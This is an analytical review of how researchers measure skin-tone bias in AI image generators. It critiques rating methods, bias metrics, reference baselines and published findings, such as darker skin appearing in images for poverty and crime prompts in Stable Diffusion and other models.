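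A low average error does not rule out racial bias, because the reference labels are human judgements. If people see Black faces as darker than a colorimeter would measure them, a model that perfectly reproduced their ratings would have the same bias and zero error. The same problem affects any model that learns from human ratings.

Matias and colleagues trained a model to judge skin tone using 42,313 images of 3,564 people. One expert labelled everyone, and two other raters checked a sample of 1,000 people. Each person got a single label for all their pictures, which should help the model learn to ignore lighting. The model came within one step of the expert's label about 90% of the time, adjusted for how common each tone was. That is close to the 88% agreement among the human raters, so the model probably cannot score much higher on labels like these. It may have learned the expert's personal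 habits along with the scale.

The model could also have learned to use facial features as a shortcut. Its input is the whole face, and the largest group of people with tones 7 to 10 came from a collection of African faces. A model could do well on these by recognising features common among Africans, even if it made little use of skin colour. Matias and colleagues found that their model also worked well on other collections, which makes it less likely that it relied on one collection's cameras or backgrounds. But facial features and skin tone are correlated in those collections too, so the test does not rule out the shortcut.

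There is some evidence that vision-language models connect skin tone with unrelated traits. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) tested models with questions such as whether the person in a picture looked affectionate. The probability of a "yes" differed significantly across the ten Monk tones for every model. This is a reason not to assume that models judge one aspect of a person independently of the others, though it does not show that they misjudge skin tone.

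Auditors do not always report how accurate their automated raters are. *DrawL* (Williams, Fitzmorris and colleagues, 2024), an audit of Stable Diffusion, used a trained classifier to assign Monk tones to everyone in the images, but its description of the method gives no accuracy figure.

### Collecting better ratings

Schumann and colleagues recommend at least two raters in each of at least five regions, or at least ten ratings per image instead of the usual three. They think one rater per region is probably enough for well-lit images. If the images are meant for viewers in a particular region, recruiting raters there may be better.

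Ten ratings for each of the 3,200 images in Balestrio's audit would mean 32,000 judgements. It takes less work to have people rate a random sample of images from each generator and use their ratings to check an AI model that rates every image. The sample should include enough images of people with very light and very dark skin, since a model that rates medium tones well may still rate these badly.

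Auditors should report how much raters disagreed as well as the median rating. If most Indian raters choose tone 4 and most American raters choose tone 6, a median of 5 describes neither group. Barrett and colleagues also ask researchers to report who the raters were and how the scale was shown to them. Cook and colleagues found that people rated their own skin 0.7 steps lighter when the Monk scale was on a white background instead of a grey one, and they recommend grey.

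Adding more raters will not remove a bias they all share, so auditors need to test for it separately. They could edit a generated face to change its features but not its skin colour, then see whether the skin tone ratings change. This test would work for both human and AI raters, and is much easier to do with generated faces than with photographs.

Example images can help raters prepare. MST-E shows the same person in good and bad light, so raters can learn how much lighting changes the appearance of the same skin. It also includes people of different ethnicities, to discourage raters from treating skin tone as a guide to race. Matias and colleagues kept similar examples on the screen beside each face and gave their raters ten pages of instructions, which told them not to infer skin tone from race. That instruction is sensible because the raters in Cook and colleagues' study showed a racial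 bias when asked only about complexion, but auditors should still check whether it works.

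## From skin tones to a measure of bias

After assigning a skin tone to every generated person, auditors must choose how to summarise the tones and what to compare the summary with. Both choices can change the conclusion about bias. If a fifth of the people a model draws have skin in the darker half of a scale, the model draws too few dark-skinned people compared with an even spread across the scale, but about the right number compared with one survey of US adults.

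### Averages and shares

Cho and colleagues averaged the Monk tones of the people in each profession. Averages make it easy to compare two prompts, but very different sets of images can have the same average. On a ten-step scale, a model averages 5.5 if it generates only the lightest and darkest tones in equal numbers, only tones 5 and 6 in equal numbers, or all ten tones equally often.

The share of people with dark skin is easier to understand, but it depends on which skin types count as dark. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (He, Xue and colleagues, 2024) used software to sort about a hundred Stable Diffusion images into the six Fitzpatrick skin types. From type I to type VI, the shares were 38%, 24%, 6%, 4%, 14% and 13%. That makes the share with dark skin 31% if types IV to VI count as dark, 27% if only V and VI do, and 13% if only VI does.

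### Distance from an even spread

Other scores measure how far the tones are from an even spread. Cho and colleagues used the mean absolute deviation:

MAD = (1/N) × Σ|pᵢ − 1/N|

Here N is the number of steps on the scale and pᵢ is the share of images at step i. With ten steps, an even spread puts 0.1 of the images at each step and scores 0. If all the images are at one step, its share is 0.9 too high and the other nine shares are each 0.1 too low. These differences add up to 1.8, and dividing by the ten steps gives 0.18, the highest possible score. If the images are split equally between two steps, those two shares are each 0.4 too high and the other eight are each 0.1 too low, so the score is 1.6/10, or 0.16.

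The score is 0.16 whichever two steps the model uses, because the formula treats the steps as unordered categories. Tones 5 and 6 give the same result as tones 1 and 10. The score isn't very sensitive to the split between the two steps either, since 90% at one and 10% at the other also gives 0.16.

The earth mover's distance accounts for the order of the tones. It is the smallest average number of steps the images would have to move to match the reference distribution. If half the images are at tone 5, for example, they have to spread evenly over tones 1 to 5, moving 0 to 4 steps each, or 2 on average.

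| Tones drawn, in equal numbers | Average tone | Mean absolute deviation | Earth mover's distance from an even spread | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 5 | 0.18 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 and 6 | 5.5 | 0.16 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 10 | 5.5 | 0.16 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 3 and 8 | 5.5 | 0.16 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| All ten | 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.9 |

The earth mover's distance from an even spread is larger for a model that draws only very pale people than for one that draws only medium tones. But it is 2.0 both for a model that draws only tones 5 and 6 and for one that draws only tones 1 and 10, because the first is too bunched and the second too spread out by the same amount. The standard deviation distinguishes these two. Since no single score distinguishes all the rows, auditors should publish the share of images at each step alongside any score. On a scale with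 uneven steps, such as Monk's, they could also calculate the distance in units of lightness (L*) instead of steps.

Scores also depend on how auditors group the images. Suppose a model draws ten occupations and gives each its own tone, so that all the doctors have tone 1 and all the cleaners have tone 10. Each occupation scores 0.18, the worst possible, but all the images together score a perfect 0. Scoring each prompt separately avoids this problem but leaves fewer images per score. With nine images per prompt, a model equally likely to draw every tone would still score about 0.08 on average, because by chance some tones would not appear.

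### Variety within a prompt

Wilson and colleagues measured variety without a scale. For each prompt, they averaged the L*, a* and b* values of all the images, then calculated the average colour difference (ΔE) between each image and that mean colour. This measure captures differences in hue as well as lightness, but it doesn't show which colours the model produces, so a prompt that produces only pale people can score the same as one that produces only dark-skinned people.

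Wilson and colleagues suggest that viewers may not see much diversity when images differ from the prompt's average by less than 5. But that threshold applies to two skin tones side by side, and viewers compare people with one another, not with an average. Two people who each differ from the average by 4, in opposite directions, differ from each other by about 8. The score may therefore understate how varied the images look. Uneven lighting also raises the score, so a model with more consistent lighting could appear to draw less varied people.

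### Choosing a reference distribution

An even spread is the simplest reference because it requires no data about real people, but whether a set of images is even depends on the scale. Suppose a model draws equal numbers of people at each of the ten steps of the Colorimetric Skin Tone scale. If these people were matched to the Monk scale by lightness alone, the palest tenth would fall at step 5 and everyone else at steps 6 to 10, leaving steps 1 to 4 empty.

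Real photographs are another possible reference. Wilson and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion XL with three collections of photographed faces. Skin lightness varied less among the generated people, with a standard deviation of 8.2, compared with between 10.1 and 12.0 for the photographs. Researchers can measure both kinds of picture in the same way, so some errors should cancel out. But Thong and colleagues found that two of those collections consist mostly of people with light, reddish skin. Comparing a model with them can show whether it makes an existing imbalance worse, but a model that matched them exactly would still draw few people with dark, yellow skin.

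Auditors can also compare one prompt with another. Wilson and colleagues compared prompts about stigmatised groups with a neutral version that asked for just "a person". This comparison needs no outside data and works well for finding associations, such as darker skin for poor people. However, the neutral prompt may itself be biased. Its images had an average ΔE of 7.98 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 but only 4.79 in Stable Diffusion XL. A prompt about a stigmatised group could therefore match the neutral prompt in the newer model and still produce people who look very similar to one another.

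A population is the most intuitive reference, but auditors have to choose which one, and even a perfect match to it may not be desirable. Nia Mucher and colleagues at the University of Virginia, who wrote *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, note that only 5% of US lawyers are Black and ask whether a model should reproduce that figure or show a more equal future. They leave the decision to the schools and other institutions that use the audit. They compare race labels with census data but have no such baseline for skin tone, so they can only compare the models' skin tones with one another.

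### A baseline from a survey

The US census counts people by race but not by skin tone, so a population baseline for skin tone has to come from surveys that recorded it, such as the General Social Survey and the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth. *Ensuring Appropriate Representation in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Medical Imagery* (O'Malley, Veenhuizen and Ahmed, 2024) used the 2012 American National Election Study, which rated the skin tone of 1,994 people on the ten-step New Immigrant Survey scale.

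O'Malley and colleagues were concerned that medical textbooks show too little dark skin, which can lead to missed or delayed diagnoses. They asked two image generators, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, for 100 photographs of psoriasis, a skin disease, from each. They then generated 100 more using a version of DALL-E 3 with hidden instructions to pick a random number from 1 to 100, look up a skin colour in a table based on the survey, and add that colour to the request. All three researchers rated each image, and they used the median rating.

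| | Steps 1–3 (lightest) | Steps 4–5 | Steps 6–10 (darkest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US survey, 2012 | 60% | 19% | 21% |
| DALL-E 3 | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Midjourney | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DALL-E 3, modified | 78% | 11% | 11% |

The two standard models produced far too little dark skin by this baseline, with only one of their 195 usable images darker than step 4. O'Malley and colleagues say that the modified version "closely matched" the population, because a chi-square test found no significant difference. But the P value was 0.04, which was not significant only because they had set the threshold at 0.01 instead of the more usual 0.05. The modified version also produced only about half as much dark skin as the survey recorded. The instructions reduced the bias towards light skin but did not remove it.

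The comparison was still sound in one important respect, because the researchers rated the images on the same scale that the survey had used for people. But the baseline was already 12 years old, and O'Malley and colleagues acknowledge that it may underrepresent groups with low election turnout. If the survey's interviewers saw Black people as darker than they were, as the raters in Cook and colleagues' study did, the baseline would contain that bias too.

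A representative set of images may not be the best one for teaching, either. Only 2.6% of the people in the survey were at the two darkest steps, so 100 representative images of psoriasis would include about three people with skin that dark. An even spread across skin tones would probably be better for medical students who need to learn how the disease looks on dark skin.

### Skin types compared with a census of race

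Lucie Joerg of Albany Medical College and colleagues published a larger study of medical images in 2025. According to Patient Care Online's *AI-Generated Dermatologic Images Show Poor Diagnostic Accuracy, Underrepresent Skin of Color*, they used four models to generate 4,000 pictures of 20 skin conditions, rated the skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, and compared the results with US census figures. Dark skin appeared in 38.1% of Adobe Firefly's images, 8.7% of Stable Diffusion's, 6.0% of ChatGPT-4o's and 3.9% of Midjourney's. They found that only Firefly's share was in line with the US population.

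The census doesn't record Fitzpatrick types, so a researcher comparing generated images with it has to decide which races count as dark-skinned. Firefly's 38.1% was close to the expected share and did not differ significantly from it (P = 0.57), so the expected share must have been near 38%. That is much too high for the share of Americans with dark skin. ConsultantLive's *Poor Diagnostic Accuracy, Limited Diversity Observed in AI-Generated Dermatologic Images* reports that dark skin meant types above IV, which would be only the two darkest of the six. In the 2012 survey, 21% of people were in the darker half of the scale. To reach 38%, a researcher would have to count nearly everyone from step 4 up, including many people with medium skin.

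A figure near 38% makes more sense as an estimate of the share of Americans who are not White. But many Asian and Hispanic Americans have light or medium skin. If the comparison counted them as dark in the population, it was inconsistent, because a rater would have classed pictures of the same people as light. A model that reproduced the skin tones of the US population exactly would then appear to underrepresent dark skin.

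The error could change the conclusions about some of the models. By the survey's figures, Firefly may have drawn too much dark skin instead of the right amount. Stable Diffusion's 8.7% could be too low or about right, depending on how the scales correspond, because 14% of the people in the survey were at steps 7 to 10 and 8% were at steps 8 to 10. Midjourney's 3.9% looks low either way. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of research on examining skin with a magnifying device, advises against using broad racial categories as biological substitutes for pigmentation, as this comparison appears to do.

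Matching the population's skin tones is also a poor indicator of whether the images are useful. Two dermatology residents could identify the intended condition in about 22% of the images they checked from ChatGPT-4o and Stable Diffusion, but in less than 1% of those from Firefly.

### Skin tone under the name of race

Some researchers who try to remove bias from image generators also confuse skin tone with race. A method by He and colleagues aims to reduce "ethnic bias" in Stable Diffusion, but defines it by the six Fitzpatrick skin types. The method generates a batch of images, uses a classifier to count the people of each type, and then steers the model away from the types that are too common. After two rounds, each type made up between 15% and 19% of the images.

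He and colleagues scored the result with KL divergence, another measure of distance from an even spread that ignores the order of the steps. It fell from 0.238 to 0.003, which shows that the classifier's skin-type labels were spread much more evenly, but not that the model drew a more even range of ethnic groups. The classifier was CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. He and colleagues name CLIP as one possible source of bias in image generators, so it may also give a biased measure of whether their method worked.

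Wang and Specia (2024) focused mainly on gender in *MoESD*, but also tested their method on "bias of race, as defined by skin color". They prompted a vision-language model to classify each person's skin as light, medium or dark, and it never output medium. By this measure, a Swedish person and a light-skinned Chinese person belong to the same "race", and two Black siblings with different skin tones may belong to different ones.

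Their score was the average gap, across occupations, between the observed split and an equal one. It fell from 0.209 to 0.127, which is like going from a 71–29 split to a 63–37 split. The method made the two answers more equal, but the score measures only the size of the gap, so it does not show whether the remaining imbalance favoured light or dark skin.

Describing these results as changes in skin tone would solve the problem of names but would not justify the target. Both teams aimed for an equal share of people in each category they happened to use. For He and colleagues, that meant a third of the people at types V and VI, and for Wang and Specia, it meant half of them dark-skinned.

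### Making the target explicit

Marzia Binta Nizam and James Davis of the University of California, Santa Cruz, leave this choice to the user. Their system, described in *Who Defines Fairness?* (April 2026), rewrites prompts. A user who wants pictures of a doctor can ask for an even mix, one that matches real statistics for a country or the world, or a custom mix. A language model, GPT-4o, looks up the statistics and records its sources and its confidence in them. The system then divides the images among more specific prompts, such as "a doctor who is Asian", in the chosen proportions. If GPT-4o finds no reliable statistics, the system aims for equal numbers of the six Fitzpatrick types unless the user chooses otherwise.

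Nizam and Davis tested the system on 30 occupations, with 50 images per occupation for each setting. Without the system, a version of Stable Diffusion drew 69% of people in high-status jobs with type II skin and fewer than 2% with types V and VI. With an even mix, the share with type II fell to 27% and the share with types V and VI rose to 30%. In low-status jobs, where the model had favoured dark skin, the share with type VI fell from 34% to 18%.

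They also grouped the skin types into light, medium and dark, and added up the squared differences between each group's share and one third. This score is 0 for an even split and 0.67 if everyone is in one group.

| Model | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic Vision 5.1 (a version of Stable Diffusion) | 0.129 | 0.030 |
| SDXL Turbo | 0.147 | 0.013 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
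| DALL-E 2 | 0.029 | 0.007 |

The improvement is large for all four models, but some of the detailed figures are inconsistent. For high-status jobs in DALL-E 2, the published scores fall by 55%, but the paper reports an 80% improvement. For high-status jobs in Realistic Vision, the starting score is 0.179, but the percentages of light and dark skin imply a score of at least 0.22.

Three earlier methods did worse than the new system on Realistic Vision. Fair Diffusion, which steers the model during image generation, averaged 0.086, although it beat the new system for jobs of moderate status. EntiGen and ITI-GEN scored 0.378 and 0.335, much worse than no intervention, because they produced mostly dark-skinned people. Nizam and Davis suggest that captions on the web mention dark skin more often than light skin, so a model responds strongly to words for dark skin and barely to those for light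 skin. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

For occupations, an "even mix" means equal numbers of prompts for each racial group that GPT-4o lists, not equal numbers of each skin tone. A deliberately extreme test shows how much the two can differ. Nizam and Davis set a target of 80% Black, 10% Indian, 5% White and 5% Asian people in high-status jobs. Of the 50 images, 43 measured as type VI, the darkest, and none as type IV or V. About 40 of the prompts would have asked for a Black person, so at least three people from the other groups must also have measured as type VI. The target pushed the model strongly towards dark skin but produced almost none of the variety in skin tone found among real Black and Indian people.

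The target and the measurement do match when the system aims for skin types directly. Nizam and Davis tried this with six prompts for which there were no suitable statistics, such as "a smiling person" and "a person suspected of a crime". Before the system targeted skin types, more than 80% of the smiling people had type I or II skin, while the crime suspects tended to have darker skin. Afterwards, the smiling people were spread almost evenly over the six types, and each type's share of the people in the crime-related images was within two percentage points of the target.

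## What skin-tone audits have found

Skin-tone audits have found fairly consistently that image generators tend to draw people with darker skin when a prompt mentions poverty or crime, and with lighter skin when it mentions wealth. There is weaker evidence that newer models link dark skin with stigma more strongly than older ones did, and that models draw stigmatised people as more alike than other people.

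### Work and income

In 2023, Leonardo Nicoletti and Dina Bass of Bloomberg News published one of the best-known audits. They had Stable Diffusion generate 300 faces for each of seven high-paying jobs, such as lawyer and doctor, and seven low-paying jobs, such as janitor and fast-food worker. They did the same for "inmate", "drug dealer" and "terrorist". They averaged the skin colour in each image and sorted the images into six categories from light to dark. Darker skin was more common among the low-paid workers and the criminals. Later descriptions of the method are unreliable. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, for instance, says in one place that the reporters used the Monk scale and in another that they used the Fitzpatrick scale.

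This method does not separate skin tone from lighting. If the model generated inmates in dim cells and lawyers in bright offices, the inmates would measure as darker even if their skin tone was the same.

The reporters discussed their work in Marketplace's *Is AI more biased than humans?* (2023), which presented it as evidence that AI amplifies bias instead of just replicating it. Amplification is harder to show for skin tone than for gender, because the US census counts women and men in each job but does not record skin tone.

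Maurya and colleagues compared prompts that differed only in family income, so they did not need a census. They took 210 occupations from an international classification and gave some of them local names, such as "boda boda driver" for a motorcycle-taxi driver in East Africa. For each occupation, they requested an identity-card portrait of someone from a high-income family and another of someone from a low-income family. They also wrote a stricter version of each prompt, specifying no make-up, a neutral expression and a plain background.

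Three commercial generators each made one image per prompt, and 2,515 of the 2,520 images were usable. GPT-5 mini, the most accurate rater in Maurya and colleagues' test on photographs, then rated the skin tone of everyone in the images on the Monk scale.

| Generator | Average tone, high income | Average tone, low income | Tone 6 or darker, high income | Tone 6 or darker, low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
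| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2.88 | 4.42 | 0% | 16% |
| GPT-5 Image Mini | 3.52 | 5.13 | 2% | 40% |
| Grok 2 Image | 4.26 | 5.06 | 9% | 35% |

All three generators drew people with darker skin when the prompt mentioned a low income. Occupation can't explain the difference, since the prompts for both income levels used the same list of occupations. Make-up and backgrounds can't explain most of it either, because the stricter prompts reduced the gap only slightly, and the reduction was not statistically clear for any generator.

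Which generator has the larger bias depends on the measure. Gemini's average tone rose by 1.54 steps and Grok's by 0.79, but the share of people at tone 6 or darker rose by 16 percentage points for Gemini and 26 for Grok. Many of the changes in Gemini's images were between pale tones that look much alike, while more of the changes in Grok's crossed the wide gap between tones 5 and 6.

One weakness is that GPT-5 mini rated skin tone from the whole image. If the low-income people wore shabbier clothes, the model might have rated their skin as darker for that reason, and Maurya and colleagues did not test for this. But clothing would have to affect the ratings very strongly to produce a gap of a step and a half, so the generators probably did draw low-income people with darker skin.

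Maurya and colleagues also say that the models "amplify" stereotypes. Their experiment doesn't show this, because they had no figures for the skin tones of real people with high and low incomes. They cite research showing that darker-skinned people earn less on average in several countries. The generators may exaggerate that difference, match it or understate it.

### Differences between occupations

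The results for individual occupations are less convincing than those for income. Maurya and colleagues report that the ten occupations depicted with the lightest skin averaged 3.36 on the Monk scale and the ten with the darkest averaged 5.25. They describe the first group as mostly professional work and the second as mostly manual or informal work.

But each occupation had only about 12 images, four from each generator. With samples this small, the highest and lowest ten of 210 will differ even if occupation has no effect. We can estimate the size of that gap from the published figures. The variance of the ratings within one generator and type of prompt was about 1, so an average of 12 ratings would have a standard deviation of about √(1/12), or 0.29. The top ten and bottom ten of 210 such averages would each lie about 2.1 standard deviations from the middle, so chance alone would produce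 a gap of about 1.2 steps, nearly two thirds of the reported gap.

Some of the darkest results are too extreme to be chance. Auto-rickshaw drivers averaged 5.58, about 1.4 steps darker than the average for all images. But auto-rickshaws are most common in South Asia, so the generators may have been responding to the place rather than the job's status. "Plumber junior" was among the lightest occupations for all three generators, which does not fit the idea that they give manual workers darker skin.

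### Crime and hardship

In *GLEaN*, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) studied Stable Diffusion XL using composite portraits. They generated many images from each of 40 short prompts, such as "a felon" and "a doctor", and discarded faces that were not looking forward. They aligned the remaining faces and took the median colour at each point to make one portrait per prompt. A program then matched the skin in each portrait to the nearest Monk tone.

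The portrait for "a convict" matched tone 9, and those for a drug dealer, felon, gang member, inmate and prisoner matched tone 8. The portrait for a deportee also matched tone 9, and those for an immigrant, refugee and homeless person matched tone 8. By contrast, the portraits for a doctor and software engineer matched tone 5, and those for a judge and lawyer matched tone 6.

Janitors, farmers and construction workers were also at tone 6, so these portraits linked dark skin much more clearly with crime and hardship than with low-paid work. However, tone 6 covers a wide range of colours, so janitors could be noticeably darker than judges and still get the same number.

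A composite shows the middle of a set of images but hides the spread. If 60% of the felons had dark skin and 40% had light skin, the median portrait would look dark. Ding and colleagues also didn't correct for lighting, so dimly lit pictures of prisoners would have produced a darker match. Still, in a survey of 291 Americans, participants who saw only the composites and their captions rated the people in the criminal roles as much darker.

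Ding and colleagues also report that emotion-recognition software was more likely to classify the darker portraits as angry. This could happen even if the model does not link dark skin with anger in general. A prompt such as "a gang member" may produce an angry expression and dark skin independently of each other, and several such prompts would be enough to create a correlation across the 40 portraits. A better test would compare lighter and darker people generated from the same prompt.

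### Dialect

A prompt can also change the skin tone of the people depicted without mentioning their circumstances. In "DrawL", Williams and colleagues tested whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 responded to the dialect of the prompt. They rewrote prompts that people had submitted to another image generator so that each was about a person, then made a second version of each with one grammatical feature of African American English. For example, "a person who is about to break a house of legos" became "a person who finna break a house of legos". They made 1,821 pairs and generated four images from each prompt.

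Overall, the African American English versions produced darker skin. Williams and colleagues measured the association with Cramér's V, which is 0 if dialect and skin tone are unrelated and 1 if they are perfectly related. It was 0.27 for all nine features together, but 0.73 for "finna", 0.44 for "done" used to mark a completed action, and 0.41 for "be" used for a habitual action.

"Ain't" and double modals, such as "should ought to", had the opposite effect and made skin slightly lighter. Williams and colleagues point out that these features are also common in parts of the American South where most speakers are white. If that explains the result, the model had learned something about who uses each construction, rather than simply treating all nonstandard English as a sign of dark skin.

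Williams and colleagues argue that a model does not necessarily cause harm by drawing dark-skinned people more often when a prompt contains African American English. People may caption pictures of themselves and their friends in their own dialect, so a model could learn the association without learning anything insulting. Some users might also like to see people who resemble them. But if a model seldom draws dark-skinned people without the dialect in the prompt, lighter skin is its default. A Black user who writes in standard English will rarely see dark-skinned people, while someone who imitates the dialect to mock it will see them often.

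### Ninety-three stigmatised identities

Wilson and colleagues covered a much wider range of people. They used 93 stigmatised identities (traits that a society devalues) from earlier research, including illnesses, disabilities, religions, sexualities, ethnicities, tattoos, homelessness and a criminal record. Each prompt asked for a full-colour, front-facing photo of a person with one of these traits, in daylight and against a neutral background. A neutral prompt asked for a photo of "a person" in the same conditions.

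The audit used 50 images per prompt from each of three versions of Stable Diffusion (1.5, 2.1 and XL), 14,100 in all, and had four experiments. The first compared skin lightness and hue across the versions. The second compared the variety of skin tones with that in photographs, and the third compared it with the variety in images from the neutral prompt. The fourth examined the seven racial and ethnic identities on the list.

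In the first experiment, the average lightness (L*) of people with stigmatised identities fell from 66.49 in version 1.5 to 59.56 in version 2.1 and 57.49 in XL. Their average hue angle rose by about 10°, from about 42° to 52°, so their skin also became less red. Wilson and colleagues call this a 23.76% fall in redness, but the change in degrees is clearer because a percentage of an angle means little.

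The researchers conclude that newer versions associate stigma more strongly with the skin types most likely to attract discrimination. However, the published results for each group show that newer versions also generate darker skin for people without a stigmatised identity, not only for people with one. In the table, a higher ΔE means more varied skin colours within a prompt.

| Prompts | L*, 1.5 | L*, 2.1 | L*, XL | ΔE, 1.5 | ΔE, 2.1 | ΔE, XL |
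|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (1 prompt) | 66.84 | 58.13 | 58.29 | 7.98 | 8.39 | 4.79 |
| All stigmatised (93) | 66.60 | 59.45 | 57.40 | 8.17 | 8.37 | 4.56 |
| Disease (20) | 66.54 | 59.37 | 59.05 | 7.94 | 8.03 | 3.93 |
| Disability (11) | 69.73 | 62.00 | 61.01 | 7.97 | 7.73 | 4.09 |
| Ethnicity (7) | 62.23 | 54.76 | 48.94 | 7.18 | 7.92 | 5.04 |
| Working class or poor (1) | 61.22 | 52.93 | 38.06 | 8.58 | 5.21 | 6.57 |

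From version 1.5 to XL, skin lightness fell by 9.2 units for the stigmatised prompts and by 8.6 for the neutral one, so nearly all of the darkening was unrelated to stigma. In XL, people with stigmatised identities were only 0.9 units darker than people from the neutral prompt. The neutral prompt had just 50 images, so its average could easily be wrong by a unit or two. In version 2.1, people with stigmatised identities were slightly lighter than people from the neutral prompt.

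The small gap in Stable Diffusion XL comes from a few prompts. Without the seven ethnicity prompts and the one for "working class or poor", the remaining 85 have an average skin lightness of 58.3, the same as the neutral prompt. Images of people with diseases and disabilities had slightly lighter skin than that. XL therefore had no general tendency to give stigmatised people darker skin.

Group averages may hide important differences. Wilson and colleagues put 20 identities under "other", including gang membership, drug dealing and homelessness, but also divorce and choosing not to have children. This group's average lightness in XL was 55.1, a little below the neutral prompt's. Given what Ding and colleagues found in the same model, the prompts about crime may have produced much darker skin than the rest.

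In Stable Diffusion XL, people generated from the single poverty prompt had skin 20 units darker than those from the neutral prompt, far more than chance could explain with 50 images. The gap was less than 6 units in version 1.5. Maurya and colleagues found that three other generators also linked darker skin with low income, and Bianchi and colleagues had already found that an earlier version of Stable Diffusion gave poor people darker skin even when the prompt called them white.

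It is harder to say how light or dark the skin should be in images from the ethnicity prompts. These prompts name Asian American, Black or African American, Latino, Middle Eastern, multiracial, Native American and South Asian people, and many people in these groups have darker skin than the average American, so a darker average is not itself a stereotype. The size of the change is more worrying. Between version 1.5 and XL, lightness fell by 13.3 units (21.36%) for these prompts, compared with 8.6 units for the neutral prompt. In their introduction, Wilson and colleagues give the 21.36% as though it applied to stigmatised identities in general, which makes the overall change sound much larger than it was.

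Of the seven prompts, "Black/African American" had the largest change in average skin lightness, which fell from 45.88 in version 2.1 to 32.68 in XL. The average for the other six fell by about 4.6 units. Cook and colleagues measured volunteers' skin with a colorimeter and found lightness values from about 30 to 70. Image and colorimeter measurements are not strictly comparable, but an average near the dark end of that range suggests that XL drew few light-skinned or medium-skinned Black people.

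Images for the prompt about Black people darkened by 13.2 units between the two versions, well beyond the general trend, as Wilson and colleagues say. They attribute this to stereotyping and say its extent is unique to Black identity, but images for "working class or poor" darkened slightly more, by 14.9 units.

### The loss of variety

Skin tones were less varied in XL than in version 1.5. For the stigmatised prompts, the average ΔE fell from 8.17 to 4.56. The share of images less than 5 units from their prompt's average, a difference viewers may hardly notice, rose from about 31% to 67%. The neutral prompt also lost 40% of its variety, so this too was mostly a general change.

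Wilson and colleagues suggest that XL may no longer capture rarer examples from its training data, but they did not test this. More consistent lighting could also explain part of the fall. Lighting especially complicates their comparison with photographs, because it probably causes some of the variation in hue in ordinary photographs. Hue varied about half as much in XL's images as in two collections of ordinary photographs, but 36% more than in the Chicago Face Database, which uses controlled lighting.

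The evidence that stigmatised people look more alike than others is weak. Wilson and colleagues report that in XL, 64.82% of the images of stigmatised people had a ΔE below the average for the neutral prompt. The abstract gives 60.29%, the figure for version 2.1. Such a majority could occur without any reduction in variety, because more than half of a set of differences will often fall below their own average when a few large values pull it up. If four images differ from the average colour by 2, 3, 4 and 11 units, the mean difference is 5, and three of the four are below it.

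The share of images with a ΔE below the neutral prompt's average can be misleading. In version 1.5, that share was 60.48% for images of stigmatised people, yet the stigmatised prompts were slightly more varied on average (8.17 compared with 7.98). In XL they were slightly less varied (4.56 compared with 4.79), but that difference is too small to support a strong claim, especially with only one neutral prompt.

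Wilson and colleagues also write in their abstract that Stable Diffusion made the skin tones of racial and ethnic groups more uniform than those of other people, stigmatised or not. This fits version 1.5, in which the ethnicity prompts had the second-lowest variety of any stigmatised group, but not XL, the version they criticise most. In XL, skin tones varied more for the ethnicity prompts than for the neutral prompt, with an average ΔE of 5.04 compared with 4.79, and more than for most of the other groups. The ethnicity prompts had also lost less of their variety since version 1.5, 30% compared with 40% for the neutral prompt.

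The ethnicity prompts can still reinforce a stereotype even if their images aren't unusually uniform. If nearly all the Black people in a set have very dark skin, viewers may come to think Black people should look that way, even if pictures of "a person" cluster just as tightly around a lighter tone. The average of 32.68 is more informative about this than the comparison of ΔE.

### Whether darker skin is an improvement

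Wilson and colleagues see the general darkening of skin tones as an encouraging move away from the light-skinned people that earlier versions generated by default, but also as a sign that stigma has become more closely associated with dark skin. Both interpretations could be right for different prompts. Darker skin in images of "a person" makes the default less pale, but in images of "a poor person" it may strengthen a stereotype.

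Comparing each prompt with the neutral prompt in the same version separates the two effects. By this standard, the darkening did not worsen bias for most of the 93 identities, because the default darkened too, but it did for poverty, where the gap between poor people and the default more than tripled.

Some of the general change may come from lighting rather than skin. The neutral prompt's average fell by almost 9 units between versions 1.5 and 2.1 and then stayed level. If the later versions drew darker or more dramatic scenes, everyone would measure as darker. The prompts asked for daylight, but Thong and colleagues found that the direction and strength of the light could move L* by up to 6 points. Comparing prompts within one version avoids this problem unless the model also lights some groups differently.

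A darker default also has limited value if dark skin remains rare in flattering pictures. Wilson and colleagues cite an investigation of Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion in which only 9% of the images of "a beautiful woman" showed dark skin. Skin tone also doesn't measure how a model depicts people in other respects. In earlier work, University of Washington researchers used software to score Stable Diffusion images for sexual content. Images of a woman from Venezuela scored 0.77, compared with 0.16 for a woman from the United Kingdom and 0.13 for one from Japan. A model that produced more sexualized images of Latin American women would have a wider range of skin tones, but few people would call it fairer.

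### Multiracial people and the one-drop rule

Wilson and colleagues also claim to have found the first empirical evidence of hypodescent in generated images. Hypodescent means assigning people of mixed ancestry to whichever of their groups has lower status. The best-known example is the American "one-drop rule", which classified anyone with any Black ancestry as Black. Their evidence is that versions 2.1 and XL gave multiracial people dark skin, with an average L* of 60 or less, although most multiracial people in the US identify as White and another race.

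The threshold of 60 is a poor test because even the neutral prompt, "a person", averaged about 58 in both versions, which counts as dark skin by this definition. That average is not evidence that the model assigned people in general to a lower-status race.

Wilson and colleagues measure skin tone partly to avoid treating race as something visible, and they stress that no skin tone belongs to only one racial group. But to infer hypodescent from dark skin, they have to treat the skin tone as a sign that the model has placed multiracial people closer to their non-White ancestry. That relies on the link between skin tone and race that they reject elsewhere.

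Wilson and colleagues could reply that they are describing averages, not assigning a race to anyone. Average skin tone does differ between racial groups, so an auditor can reasonably ask whether a model makes multiracial people darker than they are in reality. Answering that question would require measurements of real multiracial people, which Wilson and colleagues do not have. A high share of White ancestry doesn't establish how light the average should be, because "multiracial" covers many combinations of ancestry and people with the same ancestry can look quite different.

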